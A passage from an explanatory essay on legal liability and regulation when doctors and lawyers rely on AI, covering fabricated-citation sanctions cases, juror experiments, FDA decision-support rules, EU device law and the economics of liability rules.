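How much a review of 250 cases can find depends on which cases the doctors check. Suppose Utah's method were applied to the health chatbot, which wrongly approves a dangerous drug combination in one answer out of 10,000. If doctors checked 250 answers at random, they would have about a 97.5% chance (0.9999²⁵⁰) of seeing no such mistake. But the chatbot makes the mistake in one of every 20 answers to people on blood thinners who ask about painkillers. If the doctors instead checked 250 of those answers, they would expect to find 12 or 13 mistakes.

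The New York bill would help the woman most, but she would still have to show that a human would have needed a licence to give her the advice the chatbot gave. A neighbour who says that ibuprofen should be fine is not practising medicine or pharmacy. Someone who runs a public advice line, asks callers what medicines they take and tells them which drugs are safe for them might well be doing so. The health chatbot is much more like the advice line.

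## Doctors and lawyers who rely on AI

Suppose the woman in the blood-thinner example had asked her doctor about ibuprofen, and the doctor had asked the same chatbot and passed on its answer. Under section 299A, he owes her a competent doctor's skill and knowledge, whatever tools he uses. A competent doctor would have known about the interaction or looked at the label, so he cannot defend himself by saying that the chatbot sounded as if it understood medicine. His own understanding does matter, because the law expects him to understand enough about the chatbot to judge when to trust it.

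He needed to know what the company had built and tested the chatbot for, and how often it was wrong about patients like his. Its low overall error rate would have reassured him, but it got one in 20 answers wrong when people on blood thinners asked about painkillers, and that should have stopped him from relying on it. He also needed to know its limits, such as doing worse on casual questions than on exam questions, and whether this answer was based on anything he could check. He could have learned all of this without knowing how a language model works.

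### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts have applied this duty most often to lawyers. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He told it to argue that a bankruptcy had suspended the time limit, then asked for supporting cases, which ChatGPT made up. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca checked the filing for style and signed it.

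Judge Kevin Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" in ensuring that their filings are accurate. The federal rule on court filings requires an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", which is an objective standard. But Castel had raised the question of sanctions himself, and in his circuit a judge who does that must find bad faith before imposing them.

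Schwartz's beliefs therefore mattered. He testified that he never thought ChatGPT could invent a case, and this belief might have spared him a penalty if he had admitted the mistake quickly. But he had looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing. He and LoDuca then stood by the cases after both Avianca and the judge had questioned whether they existed. Castel found that they had made misleading statements to the court and had consciously avoided the truth, which is close to the wilful blindness described earlier. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

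Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and ChatGPT said it was. He would have learned more by reading the text. Without knowing anything about AI, he could have noticed that the case begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a claim by a different person who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

In 2024, another judge of the same court imposed no penalty on a lawyer who had cited three invented cases. The lawyer's client, Michael Cohen, had got them from Google Bard, which he too thought was a kind of search engine. The lawyer believed that another lawyer had supplied them. The judge called the lawyer's conduct negligent, perhaps grossly so, but found no bad faith.

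Ignorance has become a much weaker excuse since then. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. He said he had written the brief, asked ChatGPT to improve it, and not realised that it would make things up. Using specialist software doesn't remove the duty to check. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), lawyers from two large firms used legal research tools as well as Google's Gemini, and about nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong. The retired judge handling the dispute found the brief persuasive enough to look up the cases, and discovered that some did not exist. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

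Even a much more accurate tool would not excuse a lawyer from reading the cases, which is a tedious but ordinary part of the job. If each citation has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a brief with 30 citations has about a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.99³⁰).

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow in some form, advised in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers don't have to become experts in generative AI. They do need a "reasonable understanding" of what the specific tool they use can and cannot do, and they must keep it up to date. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task. They may also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from user input, so they have to know what the tool does with that information as well as how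 good its answers are.

The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts. If she has checked a smaller set of summaries against the contracts and found them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest. That is sensible, but if she checks 100 contracts and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 bad summaries in a set of 2,000. That may be fine if she is sorting old leases, but not if one missed clause could make a merger fail.

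Sanctions punish lawyers for misleading a court, but a client who wants damages has to prove that the mistake caused him a loss. Mata would have struggled to prove that the fake cases alone did so, because Castel dismissed his suit for being filed too late, and honest research would not have changed the filing date.

### Four outcomes for a doctor

Medical bodies have assigned responsibility in much the same way. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the American boards that license doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be able to give a rationale for following an AI recommendation and should record their reasons for departing from one. Following the software without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. The American Medical Association is more concerned about doctors who have no choice. Its policy is that a hospital or insurer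 that requires doctors to use an AI system should bear the liability if the requirement prevents them from reducing the system's risks.

A doctor can read a drug label, but can't find out how often a chatbot fails with warfarin patients unless the developer has measured and published that error rate.

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) analyzes a doctor's likely liability for following or rejecting an AI's advice, depending on whether the advice was right and whether it matched the care that doctors ordinarily give. The table sets out this analysis, with a qualification from later experiments on jurors.

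| AI's advice and doctor's response | If the AI recommended standard care | If the AI recommended something else |
|---|---|---|
| Right, followed | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Right, rejected | Injury, and the doctor is probably liable | Injury, but the doctor is probably not liable because he gave standard care (jurors may disagree) |
| Wrong, followed | Injury, but the doctor is probably not liable because he gave standard care | Injury, and the doctor is probably liable |
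| Wrong, rejected | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

The woman's doctor belongs in the third row, on the right. He followed wrong advice that no competent doctor would have given, and he would probably have to pay damages.

In every case, the doctor's liability depends on whether he gave standard care, regardless of what the AI recommended. This gives doctors an incentive to ignore unusual recommendations, even good ones. Suppose an AI system recommends an unusual treatment for ten patients and is right about nine of them. A doctor who always follows it helps nine people but risks a lawsuit from the tenth, while one who always ignores it leaves nine people worse off and is probably safe from lawsuits by any of them. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* and MedTech Dive both report that the safest course for doctors under current law is to use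 AI only to confirm what they had already decided. Patients then don't benefit when the AI's recommendation is better than the doctor's decision.

### How jurors judge

Price and colleagues predicted how the law would apply, but in the United States jurors often decide whether a doctor was careless. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or unusual care and a doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story, and participants judged whether the doctor was liable.

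When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it, as the table predicts. But when it recommended unusual care, participants did not similarly favour doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Participants seem to have given doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI's recommendation, and a doctor can't do both when the recommendation is unusual. This is why the table includes a qualification, and it makes the incentive to ignore good but unusual advice weaker than Price and colleagues feared.

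Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. In their experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about either a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist had no AI, in others the AI had also missed the problem, and in others the AI had caught it.

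For the brain bleed, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 73% did when the AI had caught the bleed. For the cancer, the figure rose from 65% to 79%. Using the AI therefore exposed radiologists to more blame when they disagreed with it, and gave them little or no protection when it had made the same mistake.

Some participants also learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. In the brain-bleed case, this cut support for the patient from 73% to 49%, though it made much less difference in the cancer case. Bernstein's results suggest that a defence lawyer should always tell the jury the false alarm rate. But the jurors may have drawn the wrong conclusion. If half of the alarms are false, an alarm still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look at the scan again.

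A follow-up in *Nature Health* in March 2026 varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. In both versions, the AI caught the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* explains that jurors' views depended on how the radiologist had used the AI. About 75% found fault with a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, but only 53% did if the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. Perhaps jurors took the extra reading as a sign that the radiologist had formed her own view. The extra reading didn't help the patient, since the radiologist still missed the bleed. A hospital that adopts double reading for legal reasons should still find out whether it catches more bleeds.

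The researchers cannot say whether double reading would also help when the AI misses the problem, as AJMC (2026) notes. Nor can they say whether real trials would turn out the same way, a limitation all three experiments share, because participants read short summaries and heard no experts. In a real trial, the patient's expert would put the scan on a screen and point to the bleed, which might matter more than anything about the software. AJMC also suggests that people may expect too much of medical AI, which would help explain why they blame doctors for contradicting it. If so, the verdicts could change as people get used to its mistakes.

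### Accuracy or explanation

The medical boards want doctors to have a rationale, but some of the best AI tools give results without reasons. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that proven accuracy can be enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Plausible theories about mechanisms have also misled them. In the 1980s many doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often came before sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

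Those who want reasons a doctor can check also have a good example. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and found that one had learned that asthma *lowered* the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals were sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who sent such patients home because the model rated them low-risk could have killed them. The researchers spotted the problem because that model's rules were readable, and they worried that a more accurate but unreadable model had learned the same thing.

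This example is compatible with London's view, but it shows how demanding the standard of "proven accuracy" has to be. Someone would have to test what happens to patients when doctors act on the tool's output, as drug trials do, instead of testing how well it predicts old records. Few AI tools have had trials like that. The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Aspirin stays the same from year to year, but a developer can update a chatbot overnight, and the chatbot's answer can change with how the patient phrases her question.

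Explanations may also protect patients less than their supporters hope. In a 2023 experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. With advice from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. When they also saw pictures of which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, it still fell by about 9 points, even though some of the pictures highlighted irrelevant areas. The difference between the two results was small enough to be chance. Better explanations might help more than these pictures did, but a bad explanation does little more to protect patients than no explanation if the doctor can't tell that it is bad.

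A court should therefore accept evidence of accuracy as a rationale when someone has tested the same version of the tool, for the same purpose, on patients like the one who was harmed. For many scans, no other rationale may be available. The court should expect more when the reasons for a recommendation are easy to check. The woman's doctor could have read the ibuprofen label in a minute, and relying on even a well-tested chatbot would be a poor excuse for not doing so. Lawyers can nearly always make a similar check, because citations exist so that other people can look them up. American device law also gives weight to whether a doctor can review the basis for a recommendation.

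### Will doctors have to use AI?

So far, doctors' legal risk has come from using AI badly. If AI gets much better than doctors, patients may start suing doctors who didn't use it.

Microsoft published the most striking evidence for such a claim in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and updates its hypotheses as results arrive, whereas most medical AI examines all the information at once. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without.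 On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The version of the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used simulated patients. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary, and a separate language model reveals further findings only on request. If someone orders a test that the original case never mentioned, that model makes up a plausible result. The journal cases include no healthy people, so they can't show how often the system would find a disease in a healthy person. A real patient may forget symptoms or be too ill to answer, and a real generalist would send many of these cases to a specialist. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and it measured diagnoses but not whether patients got better.

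Studies with real records show similar but less dramatic results. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) covers an April 2026 study that used cases from a Boston emergency department. On 76 of them, an OpenAI model gave the exact diagnosis or something very close at the first assessment 67% of the time, against 55% for physicians. But Gustavo Carneiro, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noted that the model was giving a second opinion, not making decisions about patients in real time. Another study that month, covered in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), found models accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possibilities a doctor should consider first, which may matter more to a doctor who urgently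 needs to know what to rule out.

None of these studies settles the standard of care, which depends mainly on what competent doctors do, though courts occasionally demand more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few other owners supplied them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to eye doctors who had not tested a young woman for glaucoma, even though the profession didn't routinely test people her age. The test was cheap and harmless, and it would have saved her sight. However, few courts have followed *Helling*.

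A patient who sued today because her doctor had not consulted a system like MAI-DxO would probably lose. Her case would be much stronger if Microsoft's planned hospital study in Boston showed that patients benefit, and stronger still once most hospitals had such a system. Failing to use a narrow tool will probably count as negligence sooner. Many pharmacies already use software that flags dangerous drug combinations, and a pharmacist who switched it off and then sold ibuprofen to a warfarin patient would struggle to defend that in court. Opinion 512 likewise suggests that lawyers may eventually have to use generative AI to do some tasks competently.

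The duty to understand the tool will also get harder to meet as the tools improve. In 100 cases as hard as Microsoft's, a doctor who always follows the system gets 83 right, and one who overrules it whenever they disagree gets 36. To do better than 83, the doctor has to recognise some of the 17 cases in which the system is wrong, and she is unlikely to do that by working out the diagnosis herself. She would need to know which kinds of patient the system tends to misdiagnose, and she can only learn that from whoever tested it.

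## How medical-device rules test AI systems

Companies must test some products for failures and show a regulator the results before selling them. In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, and it authorised its first AI-enabled device in 1995. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the total authorised at about 1,450, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

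A company with new health software first has to work out whether the product is a medical device. If it is and no exemption applies, the company has to work out which kind of review the product needs.

### Intended use

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device can be any machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software counts too, and because the definition depends on intended use, the same code can be a device when one company sells it but not when another sells it for a different purpose.

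The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The test is objective, and the evidence includes their statements, the product's design and how they distribute it. The intent is the company's, so it doesn't matter whether the software has aims of its own.

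In the blood-thinner example, an advertisement saying that the chatbot "understands your medicines" would be good evidence that the company meant people to use it for decisions about treatment. A line in the terms of use saying "this is not medical advice" would be evidence against this, but not conclusive, because a chatbot that asks patients which drugs they take looks designed to advise them about drugs.

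### The exemption for decision support

In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Act, software must meet all four conditions in the table. The middle column shows how they apply to a simple program that warns pharmacists about drug interactions and links to the official label.

| Condition | Interaction checker for pharmacists | The health chatbot |
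|---|---|---|
| It does not process medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or monitors | Met | Met |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines | Met | Doubtful if it draws on unverified text |
| It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Met | Not met, because it advises patients |
| It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software | Met | Not met, because no professional is involved |

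The FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists drug-interaction alerts among the functions that can qualify. So a program that warns a pharmacist about taking warfarin with ibuprofen can go on sale without review, while one that gives the same warning to a patient is a device. That distinction makes sense if the pharmacist is there to catch the program's mistakes.

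The fourth condition concerns the professional's understanding, not the software's. The guidance recommends telling her in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, and how the company developed and tested it. She should be able to see whether the patients in the company's data resemble her own. For each patient, the software should also show her the relevant facts and what information is missing.

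One of the guidance's examples is a program that reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the doctor has plenty of time to think. The program still fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't tell which details it took from the record, how far its results apply to the doctor's own patients, or which factors mattered most.

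The program would still be a device even if it were very accurate and really understood cancer. A crude program that looks up two drug names on a label can pass the test. A product that fails can still be sold, but the FDA has to check how well it works because the doctor can't check its reasons. Congress in effect accepted either accuracy or explanation in the dispute described earlier.

Explaining its advice may not be enough for a chatbot to pass, since its stated reasons may not be its real ones. This hardly matters for a drug interaction if the chatbot links to the drug's label, because the pharmacist can read that instead. A diagnosis based on twenty facts from a patient's record is much harder to check.

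Checking also takes time. The FDA worries about **automation bias**, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. They may follow bad advice or miss a problem the computer didn't flag. The bias gets worse in emergencies, so the FDA says software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it displays the full basis for its alerts.

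### What changed in January 2026

The FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in 2022. The agency read the third condition narrowly, so software that gave a specific diagnosis or risk score, instead of a range of options, generally counted as a device. Under the same condition, it also treated urgency as a reason to count software as a device. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics thought the agency had added requirements not in the statute.

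The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program can therefore estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test without review, but one that predicts trouble in the next 24 hours still needs it. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) thought it unusual for the agency to make changes of this size without asking for public comment.

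The FDA's reading of the fourth condition changed much less. The agency still wants professionals to get a plain account of the inputs, the data and the test results, though companies may find other ways to let them review a recommendation. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the overall revision incremental. Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a device. The FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules against it, and could reverse that decision.

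### Three routes to market

The health chatbot does not qualify for the exemption, so its maker needs some kind of review unless the FDA treats the product as low-risk. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules against some simple patient software, such as a program that reports whether the medical literature records an interaction between a herb and a drug. Telling a particular woman that a drug is safe for her goes well beyond reporting what is in the literature, although the company could argue that its chatbot is similar.

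Most AI devices have reached the market through **510(k) clearance**, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale by comparing their intended use, technology and performance. If no such product exists and the risk is low or moderate, the company can ask for a **De Novo** classification. High-risk devices need **premarket approval**, for which the company must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on comparison to an earlier product.

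The chatbot's maker would struggle to use 510(k), because the FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device that could serve as a comparison. That leaves De Novo or, because a serious bleed can kill, perhaps full approval.

These reviews assess a device at one point in time, which suits a hip implant better than a chatbot. Since 2022 the Act has let companies include in their application a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

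### What reviewers measure

None of these routes includes a test of whether the software understands anything. For a program that looks for a disease, reviewers want to know its **sensitivity**, the share of ill patients it catches, and its **specificity**, the share of healthy patients it clears.

Suppose a program with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are ill.

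| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 990 | 1,085 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,910 | 8,915 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The program finds 95 of the 100 ill patients. It also raises 990 false alarms, so only 95 of its 1,085 alarms, about 9%, are correct. Most of the alarms are false because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 99 to 1.

The program's value depends on what doctors do after an alarm. It could save many lives if they order a cheap blood test, but it would do great harm if they operate, because most alarms are false. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this difference. The program is correct for 90% of patients, while one that never raised an alarm would be correct for 99% and would miss everyone who was ill.

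If the company had tested the same program at a specialist clinic where half of the 10,000 patients were ill, the program would have caught 4,750 of the ill patients and raised 500 false alarms, so about 90% of its alarms would have been right. A hospital that bought it for routine screening because of that figure would find that only 9% of its alarms were right, even though the program worked just as well.

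An AI system often works less well on new patients because they differ from the patients it was developed on. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a study from the University of Michigan's hospital of a widely used sepsis model made by the records company Epic. The developer had reported good results. In about 38,000 hospital stays, the model caught only a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of its alarms were right.

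Software can also learn patterns that hold only in the places its training data came from. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one of which had far more pneumonia than the other. The model could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from, and that was a useful clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. It ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time on new X-rays from those two systems, but 82% of the time on X-rays from a third system.

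A competent reviewer of the health chatbot would therefore ask for tests on patients' own messages, including those from people on blood thinners, and not just on exam questions.

Reviewers also look at what users do with a device, which the FDA calls human factors testing. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone, which shows why this testing matters. For treatments, reviewers may want a clinical trial. Trials of mental health software usually assign patients at random to the real product or a sham version, because many patients improve on a sham.

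### Why most chatbots escape review

General-purpose chatbots mostly avoid these rules because of their intended use. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains that companies generally do not intend foundation models to be medical devices, though another company may build a device on one. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, closely following the Act's wording.

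But the FDA is supposed to judge intended use objectively. If a service invites people to upload their test results and then tells them what to do, the FDA could argue that its design shows a medical purpose, whatever the company's disclaimer says. The company would reply that it built a general tool and can't control every question. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that the limits of a system's intended use are difficult to confirm when the system can take on new tasks. So far the agency has not regulated such chatbots, which MedTech Dive reports are currently outside its purview. The article also quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

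A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI components, but none with generative AI. The FDA has given several generative products, including a patient app from RecovryAI, "breakthrough" status, which speeds up development and review but is not permission to sell. It is also running a pilot in which some companies can collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice.

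The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI. It stressed that products need checking throughout their lives because companies update them so often. A year later it discussed AI therapists. The FDA warned in its briefing for that meeting that such software might invent things, omit important medical information or become less accurate over time, and that a patient's symptoms might get worse. At the time, the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI. Experts at the meeting also worried about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support.

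In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that considers assessing generative AI through a "competency-based approach", similar to how doctors are evaluated, as Axios first reported in *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, describes large-scale testing of the product in the form patients would use, followed by clinical evidence.

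Medical-device rules test how an AI system performs, not whether it understands. The potemkin results suggest that exams are weaker evidence about language models than about people, so regulators who borrow from medical training should rely less on exams and more on supervised practice.

Under the FDA's discussion paper, the amount of evidence required would depend on risk, meaning how strongly the software directs someone's actions and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. The health chatbot would rank fairly high because, although it doesn't act on its own, it tells patients which drugs they can take, and a mistake can cause a serious bleed. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA paper does not settle which generative products are devices or how much evidence each level of risk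 would require.

If a device is built on another company's model, the device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model, which would help reviewers. But the manufacturer also needs to know when the developer changes the model, and the FDA has asked for ideas about how to arrange this.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA says on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over software that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The agency had received more than 500 comments by the time the comment period closed in October, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.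 Groups representing healthcare providers asked it to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The choice of route can determine whether an injured patient has a claim at all. The Act forbids states to impose device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call this displacement of state law **preemption**. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so companies argue that a jury's verdict against them would amount to a forbidden state requirement.

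Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the US Supreme Court let her sue. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which showed only that it was equivalent to an older device, and the FDA had not imposed any particular design. The court noted that the agency spent about 20 hours on an average 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a full approval.

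*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) reached the opposite result. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, and the company could not change the design without its permission. The court held that a state could not require a safer design than the one the FDA had approved. Patients can still sue if the company broke the federal requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

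If the FDA had fully approved the health chatbot without an interaction checker, the woman could not argue that a reasonable company would have added one. She would have to show something like an update that the FDA had never authorised. If the chatbot had only 510(k) clearance, she could bring nearly all the claims described in earlier sections, with exceptions where the FDA had imposed a specific requirement. In 1997, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim over the warnings on a box of tampons because the FDA had prescribed those warnings. The Supreme Court has not decided how preemption applies to De Novo devices, which often come with specific requirements.

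The FDA has not reviewed her chatbot or any other like it, so the company has no approval to rely on. She can't sue just because the company skipped the review, since only the government can enforce the Act, but some state courts would let her use the violation as evidence of negligence.

*Riegel* may fit AI badly. The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a generative AI product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. That could be a sensible way to get useful tools to patients sooner. But if the agency granted full approval on those terms, patients might lose the right to sue over a design whose dangers nobody had yet measured.

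### The European rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the manufacturer gives its product, but it has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a professional can check. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under the previous law, the EU's Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device, even though doctors used it.

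Rule 11 of the regulation sorts software by the harm a bad decision could cause. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The health chatbot would probably be in one of the two higher classes. For software in class IIa or above, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the manufacturer's evidence. The regulation has applied since May 2021, though some older products have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply.

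An AI device that must be assessed by a notified body also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Its provider must manage risks, keep technical records, and use data that suit the places and people the system is for. The data requirement should catch some of the failures that occur when a system is used on a different population. The system must also record events automatically, and deployers generally have to keep those records for at least six months, which would help a patient prove what a chatbot told her. The Act requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand what it can and cannot do and stay alert to automation bias, but it does not require the system itself to understand anything.

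These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed removing medical devices from the part of the Act that imposes the duties directly, and regulating them through device law instead.

General chatbots mostly fall outside the device rules in Europe too, because their makers don't intend them for medical purposes. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. European approval doesn't prevent an injured patient from suing, and if a company breaks a mandatory safety rule, its product may be presumed defective under the new Product Liability Directive.

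## Which rule gives developers better reasons to make AI safe

Before anyone gets hurt, companies estimate what accidents will cost them and spend on safety accordingly. The chatbot in the blood-thinner example causes 10 serious bleeds a year at $500,000 each, or $5 million of harm. A $2 million safeguard would prevent five of those bleeds. Whether the company buys it depends on what the law makes the company pay for.

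Assume at first that every victim sues, that courts make no mistakes, and that the company cares only about money.

Under pure strict liability, the company pays for every bleed its chatbot's advice causes, whether or not the product was defective. Without the safeguard, damages are $5 million a year. The safeguard costs $2 million and cuts damages to $2.5 million, for a total of $4.5 million, so the company buys it.

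Under negligence, a company that skips a worthwhile safeguard owes at least $2.5 million in damages to the five people the safeguard would have protected, and it may owe damages to all ten if courts are generous about causation. A company that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care, so it pays only the safeguard's $2 million cost. The company therefore buys the safeguard under negligence too. Under both rules, it declines the second safeguard, which costs $2 million and prevents only $1.25 million of harm.

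A rule that made the company pay only for dangers its staff actually knew about would instead discourage testing. The company would become liable if its staff tested the chatbot and found the bad answers, but if they never tested it, the company would pay nothing and all ten bleeds would continue. Changing "knew" to "knew or should have known" removes the advantage of not testing, because reasonable testing would have found the bad answers.

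A rule about the machine's understanding could make understanding either a condition of liability or a defence against it. If the company paid only when the chatbot understood the danger, it would do best with a system whose inner workings nobody could interpret. If understanding were a defence, the company would want cheap proof of it. The health chatbot already picks the right answer to the lawyer's exam question, so if judges accepted a good exam result as proof, the company might escape liability without spending anything.

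| Rule | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Company's cheapest choice | Bleeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, or "should have known" | $2.5 million to $5 million | $2 million | Buy the safeguard | 5 |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $4.5 million | Buy the safeguard | 5 |
| Actual knowledge | Nothing, if it never tests | $2 million | Avoid testing | 10 |
| Liable only if the chatbot understood | Nothing, if nobody can prove it did | $2 million | Keep the system hard to interpret | 10 |
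| Excused if the chatbot understood | Nothing, if an exam counts as proof | $2 million | Pass the exam | 10 |

### How carefully, and how much

Negligence and strict liability lead to the same safeguard here, but different people bear the remaining $2.5 million of harm under each rule. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980, this matters because both rules give people a reason to be careful, but strict liability also gives them a reason to consider how much of an activity to do.

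Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. If he hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether he drove carefully, but hardly any judge would let a jury decide whether the view was worth the extra miles. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth the added risk to other people.

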